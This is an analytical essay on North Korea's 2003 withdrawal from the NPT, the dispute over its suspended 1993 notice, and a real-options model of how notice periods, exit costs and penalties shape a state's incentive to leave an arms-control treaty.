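On 10 January North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal" (Acronym Institute, *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*). Its ambassador to the United Nations said that the withdrawal would take effect the next day and that his country did not intend to produce nuclear weapons (UN News, 2003). The White House spokesman played down the announcement, which he considered less important than North Korea's earlier admission that it was already violating the treaty.

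*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) states that by 8 April 2003 the reactor was running again and North Korea was reportedly moving spent fuel to the reprocessing plant. In February 2005, North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons. That September, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, it agreed to abandon them and return to the NPT, but the deal soon broke down over the promised reactors and American action against a bank that held North Korean money. In October 2006, it carried out its first nuclear test, with a yield that experts estimated at less than one kiloton.

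North Korea conducted the test about three years and nine months after announcing its exit. The restart came no more than three months after the announcement, and North Korea had begun preparing for it while it was still, by its own account, a member.

### Can a suspended notice keep its elapsed days?

North Korea argued that it could leave in a single day because it had already waited out all but one day of the three-month notice period. It had given notice in March 1993 and then suspended the withdrawal without cancelling it, so only the last day remained when it lifted the suspension in 2003. KCNA adds that the United States had acknowledged North Korea's special position, and quotes an American official, Thomas Hubbard, who expressed "understanding" of it in December 1993.

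The joint statement of June 1993 used the word "suspend" for North Korea's withdrawal. *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article published in Arms Control Today soon afterwards, also described an agreement to suspend, so North Korea did not invent this reading ten years later. Some accounts still treat the suspension as an afterthought. Bunn and Rhinelander, for example, write that North Korea took back its notice or, "as it later argued", suspended it.

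The argument that North Korea had only paused its withdrawal notice is nonetheless weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no provision for pausing one and later counting the days that had already passed. North Korea also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party to the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with a notice that had one day left to run. The United States tolerated reduced inspections, but that does not mean it agreed that the notice period had been paused.

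Bunn and Timerbaev also argue that North Korea's 1993 notice could not cover the new reasons it gave in 2003. North Korea complained then that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive attack. Neither grievance existed in 1993, so even if the old notice still counted, North Korea could rely only on its original reasons, a military exercise and a dispute with inspectors. To withdraw for the new reasons, it had to give a new notice and wait another three months.

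A faulty notice may not prevent an exit, however. Kirgis reads the three-month rule as a promise, not a condition of leaving. A state that broke it would still be out of the treaty, but would owe reparation to any country that could show harm from the lack of warning. Evans finds this persuasive because the clause frames withdrawal as an exercise of sovereignty. Kirgis also mentions that such a state might instead leave only when the full three months have passed, whatever date it announces. On the day of North Korea's announcement, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that an exit needed three months. Du Preez and Potter wrote that 10 April 2003 was generally held to be the date of withdrawal.

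On 11 April, Japan's government said that it had received no official notification and still regarded North Korea as bound by the treaty, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003).

The date affects whether the bomb itself was illegal under the treaty. Hiroshima for Peace notes that North Korea broke Article II if its withdrawal was invalid or if it acquired a weapon before announcing the withdrawal.

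| View of the notice | Date of exit | Time from exit to first test | Did acquiring the bomb break Article II? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The days served in 1993 still counted | 11 January 2003 | 45 months | Only if North Korea had it before leaving |
| The 2003 announcement was a new notice | 10 April 2003 | 42 months | Only if North Korea had it before leaving |
| The withdrawal was never valid | None | Not applicable | Yes |

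The argument over the suspended notice matters well beyond this case. If the days before a suspension still count, a state can give notice once, suspend it just before the period ends, and keep the option of leaving overnight for as long as it likes. North Korea did so for nine years and seven months. A government could give notice in a quiet year, when its programme was idle and other states had little reason to respond, then let the last day run during a crisis.

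If a state must leave the treaty before it can start rebuilding its programme, and rebuilding takes one month, the full three months' notice means it needs four months to resume. If it can instead use an earlier notice that was suspended with one day left, it needs only a month and a day. The same saving would hardly matter to a state that needs five years to rebuild, so a suspended notice is most useful to a state that has kept its programme close to working order. The other members then lose most of the time the notice was supposed to give them, when they already have the least time to respond.

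Negotiators could close this gap with one sentence, missing from the NPT, stating that a notice lapses if the state suspends it and that any later notice must run for the full notice period.

The missing notice probably made little difference in 2003. Other governments had known about the enrichment dispute since October 2002 and about the planned restart since that December. On the commonly accepted view, they had another three months, from January to April 2003, before the exit took effect.

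### What the Security Council did, and where the exit stands

The Council did little in that time. On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea's breach of its safeguards agreement to the Council. China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement. On 8 April China blocked a critical statement, arguing that it would complicate diplomacy. The Council met behind closed doors the next day, one day before the three months ran out, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern".

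China was one of several obstacles to Council action. Du Preez and Potter note that the United States got the matter onto the agenda but did not press for action. The Council was split over the war in Iraq, and its members then included Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and had reportedly traded missile and enrichment technology with North Korea. North Korea had also warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström wrote in 2004 that leaving the treaty had brought North Korea no negative consequences.

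The Council acted only after the test, when Resolution 1718 of October 2006 imposed sanctions and deplored the withdrawal. After a second test in 2009, Resolution 1874 demanded that North Korea immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty at an early date. Evans takes the demand to return as an implicit admission that North Korea had left, but the demand to retract the announcement suggests the opposite, since a state can hardly retract a completed withdrawal. Neither resolution challenged the reasons North Korea had given.

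NPT members have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member. At the 2005 review conference, one of the meetings they hold every five years, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate but did not display it. Ford calls this practice a "dispiriting diplomatic charade".

The International Peace Institute gives reasons for not recognising North Korea's withdrawal. If North Korea came back, an unrecognised exit would set less of a precedent. Recognition would also force the members either to punish a state for using a right that the treaty gives it, or to do nothing and make it look acceptable to prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Several governments have since proposed ways to penalise withdrawal, but the members have not agreed on any.

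North Korea's weapons programme was still a contentious subject at the 2026 review conference. Russia pushed to delete a passage on it and South Korea objected, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). A later draft did not mention North Korea, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*. The conference ended without an agreed text, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

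This uncertainty has not stopped North Korea from building weapons. It has mainly affected North Korea's treaty partners, which cannot agree whether to treat the country as a former member or as a member in breach.

### What kept the programme within reach

North Korea could restart within weeks because the Agreed Framework had stopped its programme without taking it apart. The reactor and the reprocessing plant were idle but intact. The country also had its own uranium, and its engineers had built the reactor themselves using a public British design.

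The spent fuel mattered most. Uranium has to spend a long time in a reactor before it contains a useful amount of plutonium, and the fuel unloaded in 1994 had already done so. It remained in storage in North Korea throughout the freeze, so when the inspectors left, North Korea only had to separate the plutonium already in the fuel rather than wait for the reactor to make more.

So much of North Korea's nuclear equipment survived because of the order of steps in the Agreed Framework. North Korea would accept full inspections only when a large part of the new reactors had arrived, and would dismantle the old ones later still. This protected North Korea in case the new reactors never came, but it also left the country able to resume its programme quickly for as long as the project took, and every construction delay prolonged that period. The freeze still kept North Korea from making plutonium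 for about eight years, a considerable result for an agreement that left the equipment in place.

The NPT also lets a member come fairly close to a weapon. Article II forbids members to "manufacture" one, and Evans reports wide though not universal support for reading this narrowly, to mean physically building a weapon or at most its key parts. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union proposed also banning preparations to manufacture, but the United States rejected this. On the narrow reading, a member could do some research and design work before leaving without breaking Article II, which would shorten the time it needed to rebuild its programme. It would still have to declare its nuclear material to inspectors.

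The 45 months between North Korea's exit and its first nuclear test tell other states' planners little about how long a state would need if it had complied with the treaty until it withdrew. The IAEA had found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement ten years before the exit. Many experts believed that it had separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons by then, though no public proof exists. It may also have been working on enrichment in secret. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, credit the treaty and its inspectors with exposing these violations but accept that they could not prevent the withdrawal.

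The starting point is uncertain too. Some specialists think North Korea decided to seek a bomb in the 1970s, others think it decided much later, and the International Peace Institute suggests the decision may have been gradual. If work had continued in secret, some of the rebuilding took place before the withdrawal in January 2003, and counting from that date makes the programme look faster than it was.

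Counting up to the test may have the opposite effect, because a government can have a bomb without testing it. North Korea said it had nuclear weapons twenty months before its first test. It may have timed the test to suit its negotiations, which had stalled in November 2005, or its engineers may have needed the extra months. The explosion's low yield makes technical trouble plausible but doesn't establish what caused the delay.

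## How can the right to resume be given a value?

The right to resume was worth more to North Korea, which had kept its reactor and spent fuel, than it would be to a state that had scrapped both. How much more depends on the notice period, the rebuilding time, the consequences of leaving and what rivals do in the meantime. A simple formula can combine these factors. Some of what economists have learned about firms that can close a plant and reopen it later also applies here.

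### Why sunk costs delay both leaving and returning

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that must pay to start producing and pay again to stop, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm cannot recover these sunk costs if it changes its mind. It does best to start when the price rises to an upper trigger and stop when the price falls to a lower one. Between the two triggers, it carries on with whatever it was already doing.

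*Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) illustrates the size of the gap between the prices at which a firm should start and stop a plant. Running the plant costs 20 a year, starting and stopping cost 144 each, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A firm that expected today's price to last for ever would start at any price above 27.2, which covers the running cost and the interest on the starting cost, and would stop below 12.8. If the price has a yearly volatility of 5 per cent, the firm should start above 31.9 and stop below 10.9. At 20 per cent volatility, these thresholds are 48.8 and 7.5.

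The firm waits because a mistake is expensive to undo. If it starts at a price of 30 and the price drops, it has spent 144 for little return and must either run at a loss or pay another 144 to stop. Real firms behave similarly, and Dixit noted in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that they often stay in business for long periods while losing money.

For a treaty member, the level of threat takes the place of the price. A member with no programme will wait to leave until the threat is clearly above the level at which a programme first looks useful, because leaving and rebuilding are costly and the threat may pass. Once it has left and rebuilt, it will not rejoin until the threat has fallen a long way, because leaving again would mean bearing the same costs. High exit costs therefore keep members in, but they also make a state that has left slower to come back.

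Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *I am leaving EU*, apply the same theory to political unions. In their model, a member's yearly net benefit from the union changes randomly, with a standard deviation of σ over a year, and a member that leaves can never rejoin. If leaving costs a total of X and the discount rate is r, the member should leave only when its net benefit falls to −rX − σ/√(2r). With X at 15, r at 5 per cent and σ at 1, that is a loss of 3.9 a year. The exit cost accounts for only 0.75 of that loss, and the other 3.2 comes from the chance that the net benefit will recover.

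### Mothballing and scrapping

A firm can also stop production without giving up the plant. Dixit modelled this choice in 1988 and applied the model to shipping in a 1994 book with Robert Pindyck. In Sødal's account of the model, a shipowner can lay up a ship for a yearly upkeep cost and reactivate it later, or scrap it. The model has four trigger prices, which are, from highest to lowest, the prices at which the owner builds a ship, reactivates one, lays one up and scraps one.

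The trigger for reactivating a laid-up ship is lower than the trigger for building one because the owner has already paid for its construction. By the same logic, a state will resume a mothballed programme in response to a smaller threat than would make it build one from nothing. The freeze on North Korea's programme under the Agreed Framework was a kind of lay-up, as was keeping empty American missile silos under New START.

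An owner scraps a laid-up ship when the chance of using it again no longer justifies the upkeep. Similarly, if a government keeps paying to guard and maintain idle facilities after signing a treaty, that is some evidence that it values the option to resume at no less than what the upkeep costs, although it may also be protecting jobs or putting off the cost of demolition.

### When the programme arrives late

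In the models so far, a firm that decides to start can produce at once. In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added a fixed delay between the decision to invest and the opening of the plant. A firm that can start as soon as the price rises loses little by waiting for more information, but a firm with a long delay would miss years of high prices while it built the plant. If the price falls during construction, the firm can limit its loss by closing the plant on completion. A long delay therefore gives the firm a reason to start early, especially when prices are volatile.

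Sødal found a technical error that affected all of Bar-Ilan and Strange's numerical results, and recalculated them. In the corrected example, a plant costs 1 to build and 1 a year to run, and the interest rate is 2.5 per cent. If the future price were certain, the firm would invest at a price of 1.025. With a yearly volatility of about 32 per cent, it waits for a price of 1.586 if the plant opens at once, but only for 1.112 if the plant takes six years to open.

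Bar-Ilan and Strange reported that moderate uncertainty could lower the trigger to 0.960, so that a firm would invest sooner than under certainty. After Sødal's correction, the trigger stays above 1.025 at every level of uncertainty shown for a six-year delay. At the volatility where Bar-Ilan and Strange found their minimum, the delay would have to exceed twelve years to bring it lower. Their general reasoning still holds. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of the model exactly and found that uncertainty discourages investment when the delay is short. If the delay is long enough, more uncertainty first encourages investment and then discourages it.

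A long resumption lag can therefore lead treaty members to withdraw earlier. A government that needs several years to rebuild may have to leave while the evidence of a threat is still unclear, whereas one that could rebuild in a month can wait to see whether the threat is real.

Huysmans and Crombez also find that a notice period of N years does not change the point at which a member decides to leave, but multiplies the value of its right to leave by exp(−rN), where exp is the exponential function. This holds exactly only if the member pays the costs of leaving on the day it leaves. In their equation, the member pays on the day it announces its departure, so a longer notice period should make it wait somewhat longer before deciding to leave.

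At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a year's notice would reduce the value of the right by only about 5 per cent. That reduction is plausible for a currency union, where a member waiting to leave loses little except time, but it is much too low for many weapons treaties, because a state waiting to rearm may be attacked or overtaken before it finishes.

### A formula for the retained option

The model that follows is an illustration with invented numbers. A state has renounced a programme, and some years later it needs the programme after all, perhaps because a neighbour has started to arm. If the programme were already running on that day, it would be worth V. The state instead has to leave the treaty at an exit cost of X, rebuild at a cost of K, and wait for the resumption lag, L. The value of its retained option on that day is

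max(0, V × exp(−(r + μ)L) − K − X).

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the state marks down later benefits. The hazard, μ, is the yearly rate at which the opportunity closes because a rival overtakes the state or attacks it. The chance that the opportunity is still open after a year is about 95 per cent if μ is 0.05 and about 37 per cent if μ is 1. The value given by the formula is never negative because a state that would lose by leaving can stay in the treaty.

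K and X together are the strike price of the option. Buso, Dosi and Moretto (2021), in *Do exit options increase the value for money of public–private partnerships?*, similarly treat the fee a company pays to end a public contract early as a strike price. In their model, a higher fee makes the right to leave less valuable and delays its use, and if the fee is high enough, the company never leaves.

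On the day the state needs the programme, the value it has surrendered is V minus the value of the option. As long as the option is worth something, this equals K + X plus the part of V that the state loses through delay.

The need for the programme may arise decades after the state signs. Suppose it arises at a yearly rate of λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years, and the state discounts at a yearly rate of r. A gain or loss on the day of need is then worth, on average, λ/(λ + r) as much on the day of signing. If the state expects the need once in twenty years and discounts at 5 per cent, this fraction is one half. It applies to both the retained option and the surrendered value. The state can subtract from its loss the upkeep it saves by not running the programme in the meantime.

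### A slow technology and a fast one

Let V be 100, K 10, X 15 and r 5 per cent. In the slow case, rebuilding takes three years and μ is 0.05, so rivals are unlikely to settle the matter in that time. In the fast case, the state can rebuild in a month, but μ is 1, so it will probably lose the opportunity if it is delayed by a year. The table gives values on the day of need.

| Technology | Notice period | May the state rebuild during notice? | Resumption lag | Retained option | Surrendered value |
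|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 months | Yes | 36 months | 49 | 51 |
| Slow | 12 months | Yes | 36 months | 49 | 51 |
| Slow | 3 months | No | 39 months | 47 | 53 |
| Slow | 12 months | No | 48 months | 42 | 58 |
| Fast | 3 months | Yes | 3 months | 52 | 48 |
| Fast | 3 months | No | 4 months | 45 | 55 |
| Fast | 12 months | Yes | 12 months | 10 | 90 |
| Fast | 12 months | No | 13 months | 7 | 93 |

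If the treaty requires three months' notice and allows rebuilding, the two states' options keep almost the same value, 49 and 52. If it requires twelve months' notice instead, the slow state loses nothing, because it needs three years to rebuild anyway, but the fast state loses four-fifths of its option's value.

The fast state would lose the whole option if the treaty made it remove equipment that took two years to replace. After two years, a programme worth 100 on the day of need would be worth only 12 to it, less than the 25 it would have to pay. The state would then stay in the treaty however short the notice period.

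The retained option falls to zero when V × exp(−(r + μ)L) equals K + X. Solving for the lag gives

L = ln(V/(K + X))/(r + μ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is 13.9 years for the slow technology and 1.3 years, or about sixteen months, for the fast one. Negotiators who wanted to make resumption pointless would need to impose a delay of more than a decade in the slow case, which no notice period in a weapons treaty comes near. In the fast case, a notice period only a few months longer than the one in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would be enough, if the state obeyed it.

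A longer notice period matters only if it lengthens the resumption lag and the added delay harms the state. If the slow state is not allowed to rebuild during notice, it loses about 0.6 from a fourth month of notice. The fast state loses about 6 from a fourth month.

Real programmes may combine a short rebuilding time with a low hazard, or a long rebuilding time with a high one. A state that could rebuild in a month and faced a μ of only 0.05 would keep 73 with three months' notice and 65 with twelve, so it would lose little from the longer notice. If rebuilding took three years and μ was 1, the option would be worthless even with no notice period, so changing the withdrawal clause would not affect what the state gives up.

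### Breaking out instead of giving notice

The figures so far assume that the state leaves lawfully. If the fast state broke out without giving notice, it would wait only the month it needs to rebuild, and its option would be worth 67 before any extra penalty for the breach. If the treaty allows rebuilding during notice, breaking out would gain the fast state 15 compared with three months' notice and 57 compared with twelve, but would save the slow state no time.

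Huysmans and Crombez similarly conclude that a member that wants to leave a federation will ignore an exit clause if using it would leave it worse off than seceding unilaterally. In a weapons treaty, a long notice period reduces the value of the fast state's option to 10 only if the state expects to lose at least 57 more by breaking out than by leaving lawfully. If the extra loss is only 20, the state can still get 47 by breaking out.

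A suspended notice like the one North Korea relied on would let a state save nearly as much time while claiming to act lawfully. If the fast state is not allowed to rebuild during the notice period, entering the crisis with one day of notice left would raise the value of its option from 45 to 66.

### The smallest inducement that makes joining worthwhile

An inducement is a benefit offered to a state for joining or staying in an agreement. Suppose the state gets it as a single payment on signing. If it does not sign, it keeps the programme running at an upkeep of u a year until the need arises, and then has V. If it signs, it has the payment and, when the need arises, the retained option, here written O. The two choices are equally good if the payment is

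(λ(V − O) − u)/(λ + r).

If λ is 0.05, u is 1 and rebuilding is allowed during notice, the slow state needs a payment of about 15 whether the notice period is three months or twelve. The fast state needs 14 with three months' notice and 35 with twelve. If it also had to remove its equipment, it would need 40. A state with a fast technology will therefore ask for much more at signing to accept tougher exit terms.

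The result can also be negative. The slow state gives up 51 when the need arises and saves 1 a year in upkeep, so if it expects that to happen less than about once in 51 years, it gains by signing even without a payment. A government that thought its programme useless would be in this position. It would still have good reason to ask for a payment, since the other states cannot know how likely it thinks the need is.

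An inducement does not have to be money. North Korea joined the NPT to buy Soviet reactors, and in many arms control treaties the main benefit is that a rival gives up the same weapons. That benefit is worth less if the rival can easily leave too.

The other members may prefer to pay yearly and stop if the state leaves. Losing the payments then adds to the cost of leaving, on top of the 15 already counted. For the fast state with twelve months' notice, 2 a year is enough, which is worth 40 if paid indefinitely and discounted at 5 per cent. When the need arises, the state can stay for payments worth 40 or leave for an option worth 10, so it stays. The other members pay 5 more in present value than the single payment of 35, but the state has no wish to leave.

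The slow state is harder to keep in the treaty. Payments of about 1.5 a year would make joining worthwhile, but its option to resume is worth 49 when the need arises, so the payments would have to be nearly 2.5 a year to stop it from leaving. Payments that persuade a state to sign may therefore be too small to keep it in, and its partners may discover this only in a crisis.

### What the formula leaves out

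Pindyck could value the factory in his example because widgets sold for a known price, but nobody trades nuclear weapons programmes, so V has no market price. Officials of the same government may disagree about it by a factor of two or more. If V were 50, the fast state would keep 13 with three months' notice and nothing with twelve. If V were 200, it would keep 129 with three months' notice and 45 with twelve. A longer notice period greatly reduces what the state keeps in both cases, so this result depends less on V than the individual figures do. Doubling V also moves the point at which the option becomes worthless by seven years for the slow technology and eight months for the fast one.

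The inputs also affect one another. A war scare that makes the programme more valuable is likely to make other states more hostile to any state that withdraws, which would raise both X and μ. The exit cost of 15 in this example is illustrative, and real exit costs vary widely.

The hazard, μ, depends on what rivals do, and rivals respond to an announcement of withdrawal. If the announcement doubled μ, the value of the slow state's option would fall from 49 to 39. The fast state's would fall from 52 to 35 with three months' notice, and from 10 to zero with twelve months'. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that when firms gain by investing before their competitors, the risk of being beaten to it reduces the value of waiting and can eliminate it. A state in a close race would therefore have less reason to wait than Dixit's solitary firm, and might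 withdraw at a lower level of threat.

The formula also counts K and X in full on the day the state decides to leave, which undervalues the option if the state can revoke its notice. The paper *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* makes a similar point about firms, which can gain from a delay because they may abandon the project before the delay ends. Suppose the fast state must give twelve months' notice, may not rebuild during that time, and pays nothing until the notice period ends. If a rival has overtaken it by then, it revokes the notice and saves the 25. Its option is then worth 23, compared with 7 in the table. With three months' notice the difference is smaller, 51 compared with 45.

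If the state incurred all the costs at the end of the notice period, the option's value would fall as the period lengthened but never quite reach zero. The sixteen-month limit for the fast technology therefore depends on the state incurring costs at the start. In practice it would probably incur some of them early, since the Iranian deputy Ardestani expected even a parliamentary debate about withdrawal to do harm. If it incurred X on announcing withdrawal and K only after leaving, the option would be worth 14.

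A state may also give notice before it is sure it will need the programme. Suppose the fast state must give twelve months' notice but may rebuild during that time. If it gives notice six months before the need arises, it waits only six more months, and its option is worth 34 instead of 10. Giving notice nine months ahead would make the option worth as much as it was under a three-month clause. Sometimes, though, the need will not arise. If giving notice costs 5 and the state can take the notice back, giving it six months ahead is worthwhile when the chance that the need will arise is above about 17 per cent.

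A long notice period could therefore lead states to announce withdrawal more often and later revoke many of those notices. A strict reading of the NPT rules out precautionary notices, but in practice each member judges its own reasons for withdrawing. Rivals would also have trouble telling a precaution from a decision to rearm. If they treated every notice as a decision to rearm, they would speed up their own programmes, and even a precautionary notice would raise μ.

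## What does leaving cost?

A state's exit cost includes only the losses it would have avoided by staying. Suppose a government expects an attack to do damage worth 100, and puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent if it gives notice and 10 per cent if it does not. Giving notice raises the expected damage from 10 to 30, so the risk of attack adds 20 to the cost of leaving. A member whose rivals already sanction and bomb it may therefore have less to lose by leaving than one in good standing.

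### Liability for past breaches

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose under the treaty during its membership survive unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. A state that built a bomb as an NPT member would remain responsible for that breach after leaving.

This responsibility has little effect on the withdrawing state unless another state can enforce it, and the NPT has no court. Joyner's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* cites the lawyer Masahiko Asada, who thought any reparation for a defective notice would be largely theoretical.

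States that gave weak reasons for leaving have also faced few consequences. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, under a clause almost identical to Article X, President Bush cited broad changes in the world since 1972 and no specific event. Joyner observes that no state, not even Russia, challenged the validity of those reasons.

Leaving can even improve a state's legal position. Joyner points out that withdrawal would remove the main legal argument against Iran's nuclear programme and put the country on the same footing as Israel, India and Pakistan. Binding Security Council orders would still apply.

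### Supplies, equipment and inspectors

A country that imports reactors, fuel and expertise could lose all three by leaving the NPT. Supplier governments can make this loss more certain by requiring in their nuclear contracts that the buyer return what it bought if it withdraws. They can also require fallback safeguards, meaning inspections that continue after withdrawal. These matter because the inspection agreement that the NPT requires lapses when a state leaves. An older type of IAEA agreement that does not depend on NPT membership could then take over.

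In Resolution 1887 of September 2009, the Security Council encouraged suppliers to secure the return of their goods and urged them to make permanent inspections a condition of sale. It also affirmed that a state stays responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, notes that the resolution was non-binding and that the proposals governments made in the 2000s had produced nothing else.

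Suppliers have their own reason to want such terms. The NPT forbids exports that would help another country make nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the resulting facilities. Bunn and Rhinelander warn that a supplier might breach the treaty if its customer left it and put the goods to military use.

Return clauses affect only imports, and some imports are hard to recover. A supplier can stop sending fuel at once, but it could hardly remove a reactor without the help of the government that holds it. Bunn and Rhinelander could not say what North Korea would have had to give up, since it had built its own reactor and had begun receiving Soviet help before it joined the treaty. In 2004 Germany proposed that know-how acquired through membership should also be permanently restricted to peaceful uses. Inspectors would find that difficult to enforce, because they can monitor a reactor much more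 easily than an engineer's use of her training.

Where these conditions work, a state loses more by leaving and also needs longer to rebuild its programme. If it has handed back its enrichment equipment, it has to replace it before it can resume the programme. If its plants stay under inspection, it has to build others in secret or openly defy the inspectors.

### Fewer treaty partners

Other states may also become less willing to make new agreements with a state that has left one. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, tested this using the 2,579 multilateral treaties in the UN's treaty series that had at least one ratification between 1945 and 2010. The data contain 74,255 ratifications and 572 cases in which one state left a treaty while others stayed. Schmidt concentrated on the 222 in which no other state had left the treaty earlier.

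For each exit, Schmidt counted how often other states later ratified treaties that the departing state already belonged to. Schmidt then compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had had similar trade and treaty ties with the departing state over the previous four years. If the exit had damaged the departing state's reputation everywhere, both groups should have ratified fewer of these treaties.

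Only the members ratified fewer treaties with the departing state. The gap relative to non-members averaged 7.9 per cent over seven years, and was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. Schmidt also reran the analysis with each exit dated two years too early and found no significant decline before the real date, so a gradual worsening of relations is unlikely to explain the result.

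The average treaty had about 25 members, and each had ratified an average of 2.1 treaties with the departing state in the year before the exit. At that rate they would have made 368 ratifications in seven years, and the departing state lost about 29 of them because of its exit. That is roughly one per remaining member, a small loss for a government that believes it needs a nuclear weapon.

The consequences of leaving a weapons treaty may be worse than this average. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, and the effect was larger when a major power left or the treaty had many members. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the measure doesn't include trade, aid or sanctions.

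Schmidt also studied France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France after the withdrawal, but the rate had recovered by 1972.

One state's withdrawal may also make others more likely to leave. Schmidt cites a 2019 study by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas that found this effect in withdrawals from international organisations. In a weapons treaty, those others could include neighbours whose restraint the departing state had relied on, and losing that restraint could easily matter more than 29 ratifications.

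### Attack during the notice period

A state that gives notice of withdrawal alerts its enemies that it may soon start a weapons programme, before it has a weapon to deter them. The three months that Article X sets aside for diplomacy are just as useful to those enemies for preparing a strike.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Security Council could authorise force to stop a former member from doing what the NPT would have forbidden. Ford suggests that the United States and its allies agree in advance to treat withdrawal by a hostile or treaty-breaking state as a threat to their collective security. Such a withdrawal could then justify a request for help under NATO's mutual defence clause.

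There is little evidence on how much giving notice of withdrawal adds to the danger of attack. North Korea is the only state to have given notice under Article X, and the United States came closest to attacking it more than a year after that notice, once North Korea had begun unloading reactor fuel. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in two wars, although Iran never gave notice. In both cases the nuclear programme seems to have alarmed other governments more than any announcement about the treaty.

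### Proposals to make leaving the NPT more expensive

At a meeting of NPT members in 2004, France suggested that the Security Council could bar a departing state from using nuclear goods it had acquired as a member. Germany wanted members to agree that a state in breach of the treaty may not withdraw. A panel of former leaders and ministers appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that any notice of withdrawal lead to immediate inspections. Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the 2005 review conference to ask the Council to examine every future withdrawal and to adopt Germany's proposed rule. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that withdrew.

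Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea withdrew, wanted the UN Security Council to settle the consequences before another state left. As Ford describes Goldschmidt's 2020 plan, the Council would adopt a binding resolution that classed any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace. Under the UN Charter, such a finding allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force, so it could penalise the state as soon as the withdrawal took effect. Sensitive plants would stay under inspection permanently, and the state could not use previously inspected material for weapons. A narrower version would cover only states that the IAEA had already found in breach.

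Ford, a former US official responsible for non-proliferation, does not expect the Council to agree. He thinks Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. This is a harsh judgement from an interested party, but China did block action against North Korea in 1993 and 2003.

He proposes that like-minded governments act without the Council by passing laws that automatically impose sanctions on a state that withdraws after breaking the treaty, or whose exit they judge a threat. They would also insist on return clauses in nuclear contracts and treat a buyer's refusal as a sign that it might want weapons.

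Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, oppose any step that would make withdrawal harder. They regard the NPT as unfair because five states may keep nuclear weapons while the rest must do without, and a harder exit would lock the rest into that arrangement.

Ford rejects most of this argument but concedes that states joined a treaty that expressly allowed them to leave, and that it would be odd for others to change the terms afterwards. He can also imagine a justified withdrawal, for example by Poland or South Korea if American protection had collapsed and an invasion was near. He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons in support, but overstates it. The court said it could not decide whether using such weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake.

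The objection is strong against the German proposal and the broad version of Goldschmidt's, because both would narrow or penalise a right that Article X grants to every member. It is much weaker against contract terms, because the buyer has agreed to any return clause in its contract. Article X also does not oblige other countries to keep supplying a state that has left. Members had still not agreed on a common penalty when their 2026 review conference ended.

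### When a penalty helps and when it traps a member

Huysmans and Crombez use a model of political unions to find the threshold at which a member should leave. They also ask how large the exit penalty should be. Their union has two members, and one that leaves pays the penalty to the other.

In the earlier example of this model, leaving cost a member 15, with no penalty, and the discount rate was 5 per cent. Suppose the member's partner gains 2 every year from the union and would have to spend 5 to adjust if the union ended.

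| Penalty | Yearly loss at which the member leaves | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | Leaves too early for the two together |
| 45 | 6.2 | Leaves at the best point for the two together |
| 108 | 9.3 | Stays too long |

Without a penalty, a member deciding whether to leave ignores its partner's loss. The partner loses 2 a year forever, which is worth 40, plus 5 for adjusting, for a total of 45. A penalty of 45 makes the member bear that loss, so it leaves only when ending the union is best for the two combined.

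The partner would prefer a penalty of 108, because it gains both from keeping the member longer and from collecting more when the member leaves. That penalty would keep a member losing between 6.2 and 9.3 a year in the union, even though ending the union would leave the two better off in total. The partner could accept a smaller payment to let the member leave, but Huysmans and Crombez warn that negotiations over this can fail, for instance when neither side knows how much the other gains from the union.

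The best penalty also changes with events. If the partner were losing 1 a year from the union, the best penalty would be minus 15, meaning the partner should pay the member 15 to leave.

Raising the penalty deters exit only until leaving lawfully costs as much as leaving without permission. If the member could break away unilaterally at a total cost of 40, it would do so once it was losing 5.2 a year, however large the penalty in the treaty. If the penalty were 25, so that lawful exit also cost 40 in total, the member would leave at the same point, but its partner would receive 25 and avoid the damage of a hostile break. If the penalty is too low, the remaining member may fight to prevent even a lawful exit.

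The Latin Monetary Union, a currency union of Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland, had a penalty for leaving. From 1885 a departing member had to buy back its silver from the other members' banks. Huysmans and Crombez suggest that this may have helped the union last until Switzerland left in 1926.

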